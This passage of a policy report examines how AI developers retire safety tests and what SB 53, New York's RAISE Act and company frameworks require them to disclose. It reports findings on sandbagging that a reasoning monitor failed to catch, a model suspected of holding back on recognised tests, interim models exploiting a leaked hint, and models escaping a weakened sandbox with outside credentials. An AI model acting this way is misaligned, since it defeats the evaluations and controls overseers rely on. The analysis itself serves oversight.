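If the clause had contained only the two-to-eight-hour standard, Anthropic could have used new tasks for every release without changing the text or breaking a promise. The public would have had no right to an explanation.

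A framework could also take a middle course, for example by promising to use "the tasks in the appendix, or others that measure the same ability at least as well". The developer could then immediately replace a test that was no longer useful, but would still have to be able to show that the new test was as good as the old one. Only someone with access to the developer's records could check this.

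Anthropic concluded from its review that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. Wanting flexibility is reasonable, since a fixed list would keep worn-out tests in use. Besides the change of tasks, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety buffer mentioned in the policy. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, but under SB 53 each might count as a failure to comply with its own framework. The law thus gives developers the same reason to avoid specific promises in their frameworks as the EU Code's rule on measurable tiers does.

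### False statements, redactions and fines

Even when a developer does not have to explain a dropped test, all three laws forbid it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

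Leaving a test out of a system card can make other sentences in the card misleading, even though the omission is not itself a statement. If the card for Model 5 reported that biological capability had fallen from 90% to 22%, when the two scores came from different tests, the developer would struggle to defend the comparison as reasonable. "We found no evidence that Model 5 has dangerous virology skills" would also be misleading, though less obviously, because Model 4's score of 90% is evidence about its successor. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in US securities law when it held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. A court would not have to read the AI laws the same way, but the distinction fits their wording, which prohibits only statements.

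Under the redaction rules, a developer may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Oddly, a developer that ran the virology test and blacked out the score would have to give readers some explanation, but one that stopped running the test would not.

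The fines are small for companies of this size. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement or does not follow its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's $500 million criterion, and much less for the leading developers. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a researcher who notices a missing test cannot take the developer to court.

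New York could become considerably stricter. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). State lawmakers have also proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0", with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS, in *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. The bill would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, which would give that officer a reason to ask why a test is missing.

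New York may be able to require explanations under its existing law. The RAISE Act lets the office that administers it adopt rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. This power seems to cover a rule requiring release reports to list every test dropped since the previous model, with a reason for each. California's SB 53 only encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and that regulators should be able to update the rules.

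### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Developers published frameworks before any state required them. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies by 2025. METR has drafted a template for a framework that would satisfy both the EU Code and SB 53. The template (METR, 2025) has sections for the events that should lead a company to reassess its framework and for a changelog.

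Anthropic now has two frameworks. It continues to update the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published the Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, presenting it as meeting the law's requirement to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. If only the compliance document counts as the statutory framework, Anthropic has no legal duty to justify changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. An attorney general might disagree, because that policy also fits the laws' broad definition of a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

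Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticises the arrangement in a list of complaints that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin describes the compliance framework as a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. But having two documents need not leave the public worse informed about tests, as long as Anthropic keeps its voluntary promises about the stronger one.

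Those promises are fairly good. Anthropic has promised to log all changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website and in a changelog inside the document. The website gives a date and a reason for each new version and, for most of the recent ones, links to a copy with the edits marked. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, goes back to the first version. The *Risk Report* of August 2026, in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its models together, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

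But this is a record of changes to the policy, and recent versions define thresholds as capabilities. The threshold for automated AI research, for example, is about whether AI has doubled the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic could replace every test it uses to estimate this without editing the threshold. A new threshold can also make an old test irrelevant. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, explaining in the log that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". A reader would have to study the marked-up copy to find out what had changed, and still wouldn't know which tests were no longer relevant.

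An important change can be hard to find even in a carefully kept log. In 2025 the news site Obsolete reported, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that Anthropic might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, one of its higher safety levels. After the company responded, Obsolete clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history, but had not highlighted it on the page.

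Anthropic is more thorough with the goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it keeps the full text of each goal it has completed or meaningfully changed, with the original target date and an account of what happened. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic completed it on 6 October 2026, removed it from the roadmap on 19 October, and described how it had compared the new method with its public bug bounties. An archive of retired tests could use the same format.

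OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define their thresholds mainly as capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) distinguishes automated tests that the company can run often from slower "deep dives" that rely more on experts, but it does not commit the company to particular tests of either kind. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) relies on early-warning evaluations, which are meant to alert the company before a model reaches a critical level. Neither company would have to edit these passages to replace a virology test. The table describes these 2025 versions, which the companies may have revised since.

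| Framework | Does it name tests? | How does the developer report changes? | Who approves a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | It states thresholds as capabilities | Dated log with reasons, marked-up copies and a changelog | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, under the October 2024 version |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 does not require it to | SB 53 requires a public justification of material changes within 30 days | SB 53 requires internal governance but does not say who must approve |
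| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No, it describes kinds of test | Change log in the document | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | No, it describes early-warning evaluations | Blog post with each new version | Internal bodies review responses to a threshold, which is a different decision |

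The last column shows who approves changes to the framework. If the framework doesn't mention a test, those approvers have no formal role in dropping it, and the decision may be left to the team that runs the tests.

Meta's 2025 framework is even further from naming tests. Under it, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could lead to them, and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one. By contrast, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 named public benchmarks and set numerical limits. For example, xAI committed to keeping a model's rate of dishonest answers below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. If that were xAI's framework under SB 53, the company could hardly drop MASK without a public justification. The limit is lenient, and critics can reasonably doubt whether the benchmark measures what matters, but they would at least know when xAI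 stopped using it.

A company can rewrite its own voluntary policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee in February 2026, says that Anthropic has always been able to revise its policy, and that the text had always warned that the company might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Under state law, a developer can now be fined for breaking its statutory framework, but it can avoid the fine by changing the framework first and publishing its reasons.

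### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

A change to a framework can retire a whole group of tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous models, and persuasion. OpenAI rated each model from "low" to "critical" in every category and would not release one that remained above "medium" after safeguards.

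In August 2024, persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o reached "medium". OpenAI's later persuasion tests included comparing a model's arguments with those of people on a Reddit debating forum, and checking whether the model could manipulate another model into handing over money.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of the framework, which no longer tracked persuasion. The system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, released the next day, reported results for the three remaining categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

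OpenAI explained the decision by saying that the new framework was for severe harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it judged persuasion not to meet the criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on using them for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

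The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. The two companies evidently disagreed about whether manipulation could cause enough harm for such frameworks to cover it.

OpenAI explained its decision well by the standards of this field, telling readers what it had removed, why, and where the responsibility had moved. But neither replacement measures how persuasive a model is. A ban on political campaigning limits what customers may do with the model, and an investigation may catch some of those who break the rules. The published ratings ended at "medium", so outsiders could no longer see whether a later model would have reached "high", the level that would previously have blocked its release.

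Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the change log did not mention that the company had reduced its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models (versions given additional training for a particular purpose). This change was less conspicuous than the removal of an entire category, and it became widely known only because an outsider compared the two texts.

SB 53 was not yet in force when OpenAI removed the persuasion section from its framework, and it might not have required a justification anyway. A statutory framework consists of protocols for catastrophic risk, and mass persuasion does not fit easily into the kinds of incident that the laws list, so OpenAI could have argued that the section was voluntary. That argument would not work for biological weapons, and a developer that removed that category from its statutory framework today would have to publish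 its reasons within 30 days.

### What safety cases would change

In autumn 2026, OpenAI added safety cases to its rules, as described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

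Safety cases could make a dropped test easier to notice, because they tie each piece of evidence to a claim. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, for example, the argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though Anthropic acknowledges in a later section on limitations that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes. If Anthropic retired a test that supported this claim, it would have to find other evidence, weaken the claim or accept a larger gap in the argument. A reader could compare two successive reports to see which it had done.

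However, a safety case does not have to mention a retired test, and a developer can reorganise the argument so that the old evidence no longer has an obvious place in it. How much outsiders benefit also depends on what the developer publishes. The state laws require only summaries of risk assessments, which may leave out the links between tests and claims that make a safety case useful.

Developers sometimes explain such a shift even when no rule requires it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, beyond which its policy required a written case about misalignment risks. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, though the policy did not yet require one. It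 had promised to do so for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

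## What have system cards said when a test was dropped?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their safety tests are becoming less useful. OpenAI usually names the tests it drops, and its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has a section called "Retiring Evaluations". Anthropic more often describes the problem in general terms and then relies on other evidence, such as capability trends, its staff's judgement and outside testing. The fullest explanations so far concern tests with reassuring results, while the explanation was usually only a sentence or two when models had passed a test of a dangerous ability.

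Useful points of comparison are whether the developer named the test, gave a reason for dropping it, named a replacement, and linked the old results to the new ones. The best link is an overlap run, in which the developer gives the same model both tests.

### OpenAI's refusal test

The clearest early example is a test of whether models refuse improper requests, which is not a dangerous capability evaluation. OpenAI wrote in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent that its standard set of requests for disallowed content, such as hateful material or illicit advice, had "become relatively saturated" and no longer gave a useful signal. It introduced Production Benchmarks, a harder set of longer conversations that resemble real use, and said it would soon stop publishing the old set.

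OpenAI ran ChatGPT agent on both the old and new test sets. On the old set, the model scored 1.000 in six of eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. On the new set, its scores ranged from 0.803 for threatening harassment to 0.989 for extremism. OpenAI also ran the older o3 model on the new set, and it scored lower in every category, so readers could see that the new set separated models that the old one could not.

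OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, repeated the notice and again included both sets. On the new set, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, at handling threatening hate and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's reviewers judged the failures in the second category to be of low severity. A test on which every model scores close to 1.000 has little room to show such a decline.

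OpenAI was still explaining why it had made the change more than a year later, in the Astra card. It also warned readers not to compare the latest scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. A test can therefore keep its name while its contents change, and only scores from the same table are safe to compare.

OpenAI did well on all four points here, but the announcement was easy to make because a near-perfect score on a refusal test is good news for the developer.

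### Two biology tests that models were failing

OpenAI gave a similarly full account of retiring two dangerous capability evaluations in the Astra card. Both related to its "Critical" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI had used three biological design tests for this threshold, and it retired two, kept one and added three new ones.

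In one of the retired tests, the model received five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that exactly one would, but it found from the transcripts that some interim versions had inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". The other retired test asked the model to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and scored them using another AI model's predictions rather than laboratory measurements. OpenAI feared that it would become hard to tell whether a stronger model understood more biology or had only learned to copy the scoring model's mistakes.

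OpenAI nevertheless ran both tests on Astra a final time. The table shows most of the results. Where OpenAI tested both Astra and a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, the table gives the higher score. Higher scores mean greater capability.

| Test for the Critical threshold | Status | OpenAI's line | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the protein that binds | Retired | 30% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
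| Designing DNA that binds | Retired | 90% | 13.7% | 11.27% |
| Predicting whether a viral shell packages properly | Kept | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting the effects of changes to a human protein | New | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells | New | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

In the third new test, the model predicts how a virus and its bacterial host will evolve together. Lower scores are better, and Astra's best was 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40. Astra therefore stayed on the safe side of all the old and new thresholds.

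Neither retired test was saturated. Both supported OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was below the Critical threshold, so a wish to hide bad results would not explain dropping them. OpenAI also stated that it was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, which addresses the suspicion that a developer might look for a new test after seeing an unwelcome score. It did not state whether it set the new tests' cutoff scores before seeing Astra's results. It called those cutoffs preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

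The explanation does not account for Astra's score of zero, well below Sol's 7.6%. A model that knew exactly one of the five proteins would bind could score about 20% by picking one at random, so the leaked hint should have raised scores. Astra's zero may reflect how it answered, for example by rejecting all five candidates every time, rather than a loss of ability. Now that OpenAI has retired the test, outsiders may never learn the cause.

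The overlap run also does not show whether the new lines are stricter than the old ones, because the models were below the lines on both sets of tests. That would become clear only if a model passed one set and failed the other.

### Biology tests that models had passed

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns whether a model can help novices with known threats. Astra passed three of the four tests for it, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three. OpenAI had already raised this possibility in the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers had at least one release's notice and another set of scores.

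OpenAI's reason for dropping the tests is less clear than its notice. It believes that the first test, 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, could be saturated, which is plausible because Astra scored 90% with refusals counted as correct. It also described the second, TroubleshootingBench, as possibly approaching saturation. Astra scored 48.44% on that test, or 63.46% with the same adjustment, which is well above the 36.4% line but far from perfect. Even 63% is not near the ceiling by Akhtar and colleagues' definition. Perhaps many of the remaining questions have no reliable answer, or scores have stopped rising for some other reason.

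Retiring these two tests would also change the summary of Astra's results from above the line on "three out of four" tests to "one out of two", without any change in the model. Of the remaining tests, Astra was above the line on the virology questions and below it on the questions about published laboratory protocols, where its adjusted score was 45.37% and the line was 54%. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025 and is unlikely to reverse that because of a new tally. But a reader who saw only the later card could think the evidence had become weaker.

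The choice of tests can also affect how much progress a model seems to have made. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November 2026 card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that scores on the company's High-level biology tests fell slightly. An outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in the same model. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back, though the two sets of tests may instead have measured different skills.

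### OpenAI's cyber and self-improvement tests

OpenAI gave a much shorter explanation for its cyber tests. In the Astra card, it wrote that it had retired its internal capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued security flaws. It said it retired them because both had become saturated. It retired a third evaluation, VulnLMP, in favour of newer automated tests and expert-led assessments. The cyber section contains no final scores for any of the three.

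The missing scores matter less than they would have in biology. OpenAI had used the two saturated tests to assess whether models reached High, and it concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the level above, so no score on those tests could have led to a higher rating. Still, final scores on both tests would have let readers check that they were saturated, as OpenAI claimed.

OpenAI did run GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the new tests. On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a program does without its source code, Sol solved 68.7% of the challenges within four attempts and Astra solved 99.2%. On a set of 22 attacks on software resembling OpenAI's own systems, Sol succeeded once and Astra ten times. A reader who has Sol's scores on the old tests can use Sol to link the old tests to the new ones.

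Some of the replacements are already nearly useless for measuring further progress. Astra scored close to the maximum on SRE-Bench, which was new in this card. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that the model's knowledge of old flaws inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI kept the test but added a version built from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. This is a good way to deal with contamination because readers can still follow scores on the old test and can check them against the new version.

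The third category in OpenAI's framework is AI self-improvement, which concerns models that can do AI research. OpenAI introduced a new group of tests for it with GPT-5.6 Sol and explained the change again in the Astra card. One older test, Monorepo-Bench, was becoming saturated. Another, OPQA, contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. OpenAI wrote that this made the results harder to interpret. Unsolvable problems also lower a model's score, so earlier OPQA results may have made models look less capable than they were.

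OpenAI repurposed Monorepo-Bench to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A test the model normally does well on is useful for this because a deliberate failure stands out. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on Monorepo-Bench and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught none of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. The finding comes from models following instructions, but it gives readers a reason to be careful with low scores on replacement tests.

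The new self-improvement tests have at least stayed the same for several releases. OpenAI used the same five tests for GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's account of the later card. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold and GPT-6 Astra did not, and readers could attribute the difference to the models because the tests had not changed.

### Anthropic's tests of automated AI research

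Anthropic's tests in this area stopped being useful during 2026, and the company acknowledged this at the time, first for Claude Opus 4.6 and then for Claude Mythos Preview (described in the first section). For Mythos Preview, it gave saturation as the reason but described the tests as a group, so readers can't tell from its account what happened to each one.

Once the test was dropped, other evidence had to support the conclusion. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below the level of the company's human engineers and that the model's capabilities were on the expected trendline. It said outside testing by METR was consistent with this. In September, the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again cited METR's findings as support.

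A trendline is reasonable evidence for a threshold defined by a doubled rate of progress, because the trend should steepen if progress speeds up that much. But a trendline shows an acceleration only after it has begun, whereas a good test could give some warning. A trendline also can't show which research skills a model lacks, so it doesn't do the same job as the tests it replaced.

The limits of this approach became clear in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic reported that its capability index, a single measure of general ability, now fitted a steeper trend better than the one-time jump it had described earlier. Anthropic still concluded that using the model internally did not double the company's rate of AI progress.

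Mowshowitz disputes this conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He cites a point estimate of 1.88 for the speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 refits of the trend, 32 gave a result of 2 or more. He argues that Anthropic therefore could not rule out having crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz is right about the numbers. An estimate of 1.88 is some evidence that the true figure is below 2, but the margin is too thin to confidently rule out a figure of 2 or more. The invented model that scored 46% against a line of 50% had the same problem. Anthropic's best defence is that the estimate concerns the company's overall trend, and the contribution of one model might be smaller. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing the day after the release that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models,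 which counts because the threshold applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" enough acceleration. The two statements are compatible, but the more important one was not in the system card.

METR's testing did not settle the matter either. METR found it unlikely, but was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, which is a separate and harder condition than doubling the rate of progress. This finding is somewhat more reassuring because METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model.

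Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research, which makes results harder to compare over the whole year. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the updated threshold. "Not crossed" in November therefore does not mean exactly what it meant in February.

### Anthropic's cyber tests

Anthropic has often summarised its cyber results by ranking models. In June, it placed Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests. It also named four of the tests on which Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

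By November, ExploitBench was "essentially saturated", in Mowshowitz's words. OSS-Fuzz had been renamed Binary Exploitation Benchmark, so a reader who compared only the names would think Anthropic had retired one test and introduced another. ExploitGym still had plenty of room for higher scores. The new model solved 341 of its 869 challenges (39%), though some of the rest may be impossible.

A test can still distinguish between models when one scores near 90%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. With this many flaws, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so the test clearly separates the two models. On a 100-question test, the same scores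 would be too close to tell apart with confidence.

Anthropic also makes it easy to compare models on a different kind of test, which measures whether they break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic published the older models' results alongside the new one's, so readers don't have to collect them from several cards.

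Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 still could not carry out cyber operations completely and autonomously, an ability that would have put it in a higher tier. The cyber results don't include a threshold for rejecting that conclusion, and Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. ExploitBench is saturated, so it can no longer support the conclusion. A score of 39% on ExploitGym supports it only if Anthropic explains how high a score would have to be to count against it.

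### How the cases compare

The table grades the clearest retirements. For Anthropic's AI research tests, it covers the change in evidence that the company described in its Mythos Preview card and completed in later cards.

| Case | Test named? | Reason given? | Replacement named? | Old and new results linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disallowed content (2025) | Yes | Yes, saturation | Yes | Yes, two releases had results from both sets |
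| OpenAI, two biology tests (2026) | Yes | Yes, a separate fault in each | Yes, three tests | Yes, Astra took all of them |
| OpenAI, three cyber tests (2026) | Yes | Yes for two, saturation. For the third, only that other tests replaced it | Yes | Partly, through Sol's scores on the new tests |
| OpenAI, self-improvement tests (2026) | Yes | Yes, saturation and unsolvable problems | Yes, five tests | Not in the Astra card |
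| Anthropic, AI research tests (2026) | As a group | Yes, saturation | Other evidence, not a like-for-like test | Partly, through the capability index |

OpenAI's better marks for the first two cases fit its incentives, because the results were favourable. But the shorter accounts also have an innocent explanation. Once OpenAI had declared Astra Critical in cyber, the most damaging admission its framework allows, a careful history of the easier tests would have added little to the decision. Anthropic's case is harder to excuse this way, because it was still arguing that its models had not crossed the threshold, and the loss of its most objective tests bore directly on that conclusion.

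No rule clearly required OpenAI to write its "Retiring Evaluations" section, and the company could leave it out next time. The section shows that a developer can describe a test's fault, publish the last scores and introduce new tests without revealing dangerous information. OpenAI withheld details elsewhere in the card, including the names of products in which Astra had found flaws.

### Testing less without retiring a test

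Two other practices reduce the evidence in a card even though the developer may still regard every test as valid.

Anthropic has announced a general policy of giving less detail once a model has crossed a threshold, as the first section described. Once Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons, the main question became whether it could help create new ones. Results on known weapons would no longer change the model's classification, but they would still help outsiders judge how strong the safeguards should be.

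OpenAI's cards show that a developer can keep publishing tests for a threshold after it starts treating models as having reached it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and it was still publishing four tests for that threshold 14 months later. In cyber, it dropped the tests for High but reported harder ones after deciding that Astra was Critical. Critical is the top level in the framework, so the harder tests have no higher threshold to rule out, and OpenAI could drop them without affecting any classification. They are useful mainly for designing safeguards and seeing how quickly capabilities are growing.

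The other practice is inherited clearance, in which a developer relies on an assessment of a different model. This is safest when the assessed model is the stronger of the two, as when Anthropic judged Opus 5 no riskier in chemistry and biology than Mythos 5.

But any doubt about Mythos 5 also applies to Opus 5. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 could not help create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. "No riskier than Mythos 5" is therefore a weaker assurance than it sounds, and readers of the Opus 5 card also need the Mythos 5 card, especially its caveats.

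OpenAI has reasoned in the opposite direction. One version of GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking-pro, was the ordinary reasoning model with extra computing power, which let it work along several lines at once. OpenAI treated the ordinary version's results as "strong proxies" and did not rerun the evaluations. This is easier to defend for the tests that followed this statement, which mostly concern behaviour such as refusals and deception. It would be a poor argument for ruling out a dangerous capability, because extra computing power can help a model solve problems it would otherwise fail. OpenAI itself warns that trying harder to draw out a model's abilities could reveal some that its tests missed.

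Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, so a test of its raw ability applies to both. A test of one's safeguards does not apply to the other, because Anthropic gives Fable stronger protections in cybersecurity and biology so that it can offer the model to everyone.

### Results that may exist but are not in the card

A missing score does not show that the developer skipped the test. OpenAI planned to "stop publishing" its older disallowed-content set, which does not necessarily mean it would stop running it. The company might reasonably keep using the set as an easy-to-run automated test for sudden failures. If a later model did much worse on the old requests, readers of its card might not find out.

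It is similarly unclear whether Astra took the cyber tests. OpenAI must have had high scores from some recent model to know that its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench had become saturated, but those scores could have come from Sol, Astra or both. OpenAI could have said whether Astra had taken the tests without publishing the scores.

OpenAI almost certainly has unpublished results for the protein test in the biology section. It found the test's fault by reading transcripts from interim versions of its models, so those versions must have taken the test. Their scores could show how much the leaked hint helped. Developers often run tests on many interim versions, and publishing every result would make the important ones hard to find. But when a fault leads a developer to withdraw a test, the scores from the runs that exposed it are among the most useful it could publish.

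Anthropic has described some of its AI research results without giving exact scores. METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes a result Anthropic gave it from an internal benchmark of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Mythos 5.2 solved "a clear majority" of them. It also nearly saturated another internal task on which earlier models had solved between half and three quarters. Readers can learn from these descriptions that the tests exist and that the model did well, but without the numbers, nobody outside the company can tell how soon the new tests will also be too easy.

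## How do outside trackers compare releases, and what have they found?

Several outside groups record or grade what AI developers publish about their safety tests. Most look at one document per company, so they show which developer reports the most detail but not which tests a developer has stopped using. Readers can still use their records to look for dropped tests. For example, in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed ten chemical and biological tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) listed four of the ten under the same names, renamed one, replaced one with a different study, and left out four.

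### What the AI Safety Index records

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares safety practices at leading AI companies. Its evidence sheets have a column for each company and a row for each kind of risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. If a company reported testing its model for a risk, the cell usually names the tests and roughly indicates how much detail the company provided. Most of the other cells read "None" or "Not Mentioned".

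The July 2025 sheet covers seven companies and includes page counts for model cards. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 had 122 pages, 36 of them on the most severe risks. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages, 8 of them on those risks. The Future of Life Institute found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3. The November 2025 sheet covers eight companies and gives more detail on methods, such as which companies had run their final tests on the version of the model they released.

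Both sheets are designed to compare companies with one another. Neither has a column for a company's previous model, so if a developer drops a test between editions, the later sheet just has a different list of tests.

A reader can put the two editions side by side, however. In July, the sheet listed five tests of AI self-improvement for OpenAI's o3, including a set of interview questions for research engineers. In November, the list for GPT-5 had the other four tests and two new ones, MLE-Bench and OPQA, but no interview questions. The sheets have no place for a reason, so the reader would have to look for one in OpenAI's own documents. (OPQA is the test that OpenAI later replaced after finding that some of its problems were impossible to solve.)

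This method works only for companies that name their tests. In biology and chemistry, three of the seven companies named theirs in July and four of the eight did in November, when xAI joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta reported that experts had designed tests for Llama 4 but gave no names or scores, so it could drop all of them without any tracker noticing.

Comparing the sheets can also raise false alarms. Both editions cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, but three vulnerability-detection challenges appear only in July's list of its cyber tests, and a set called InterCode-CTF appears only in November's. Google DeepMind may have changed its tests between the preview version and the final one, or the Institute may have summarised them differently. A reader would have to check the original cards to find out.

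The November sheet also records a removal that comparing test names would not reveal. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a public set of seven AI research tasks, in both editions. In November the Institute noted that the company had run five of the tasks and omitted two because of security concerns about internet access.

### STREAM and the three reports it was tried on

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological tests, allows a more exact grade. The first version's 28 criteria cover how a test relates to a threat, how the developer built and scored it, how hard the developer tried to elicit the ability, what the model and any human participants scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard grades how well a developer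 reports its tests, so it could give full marks to a clear report of a bad test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then discussed the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

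OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 criteria and missed seven entirely. None of the companies published an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

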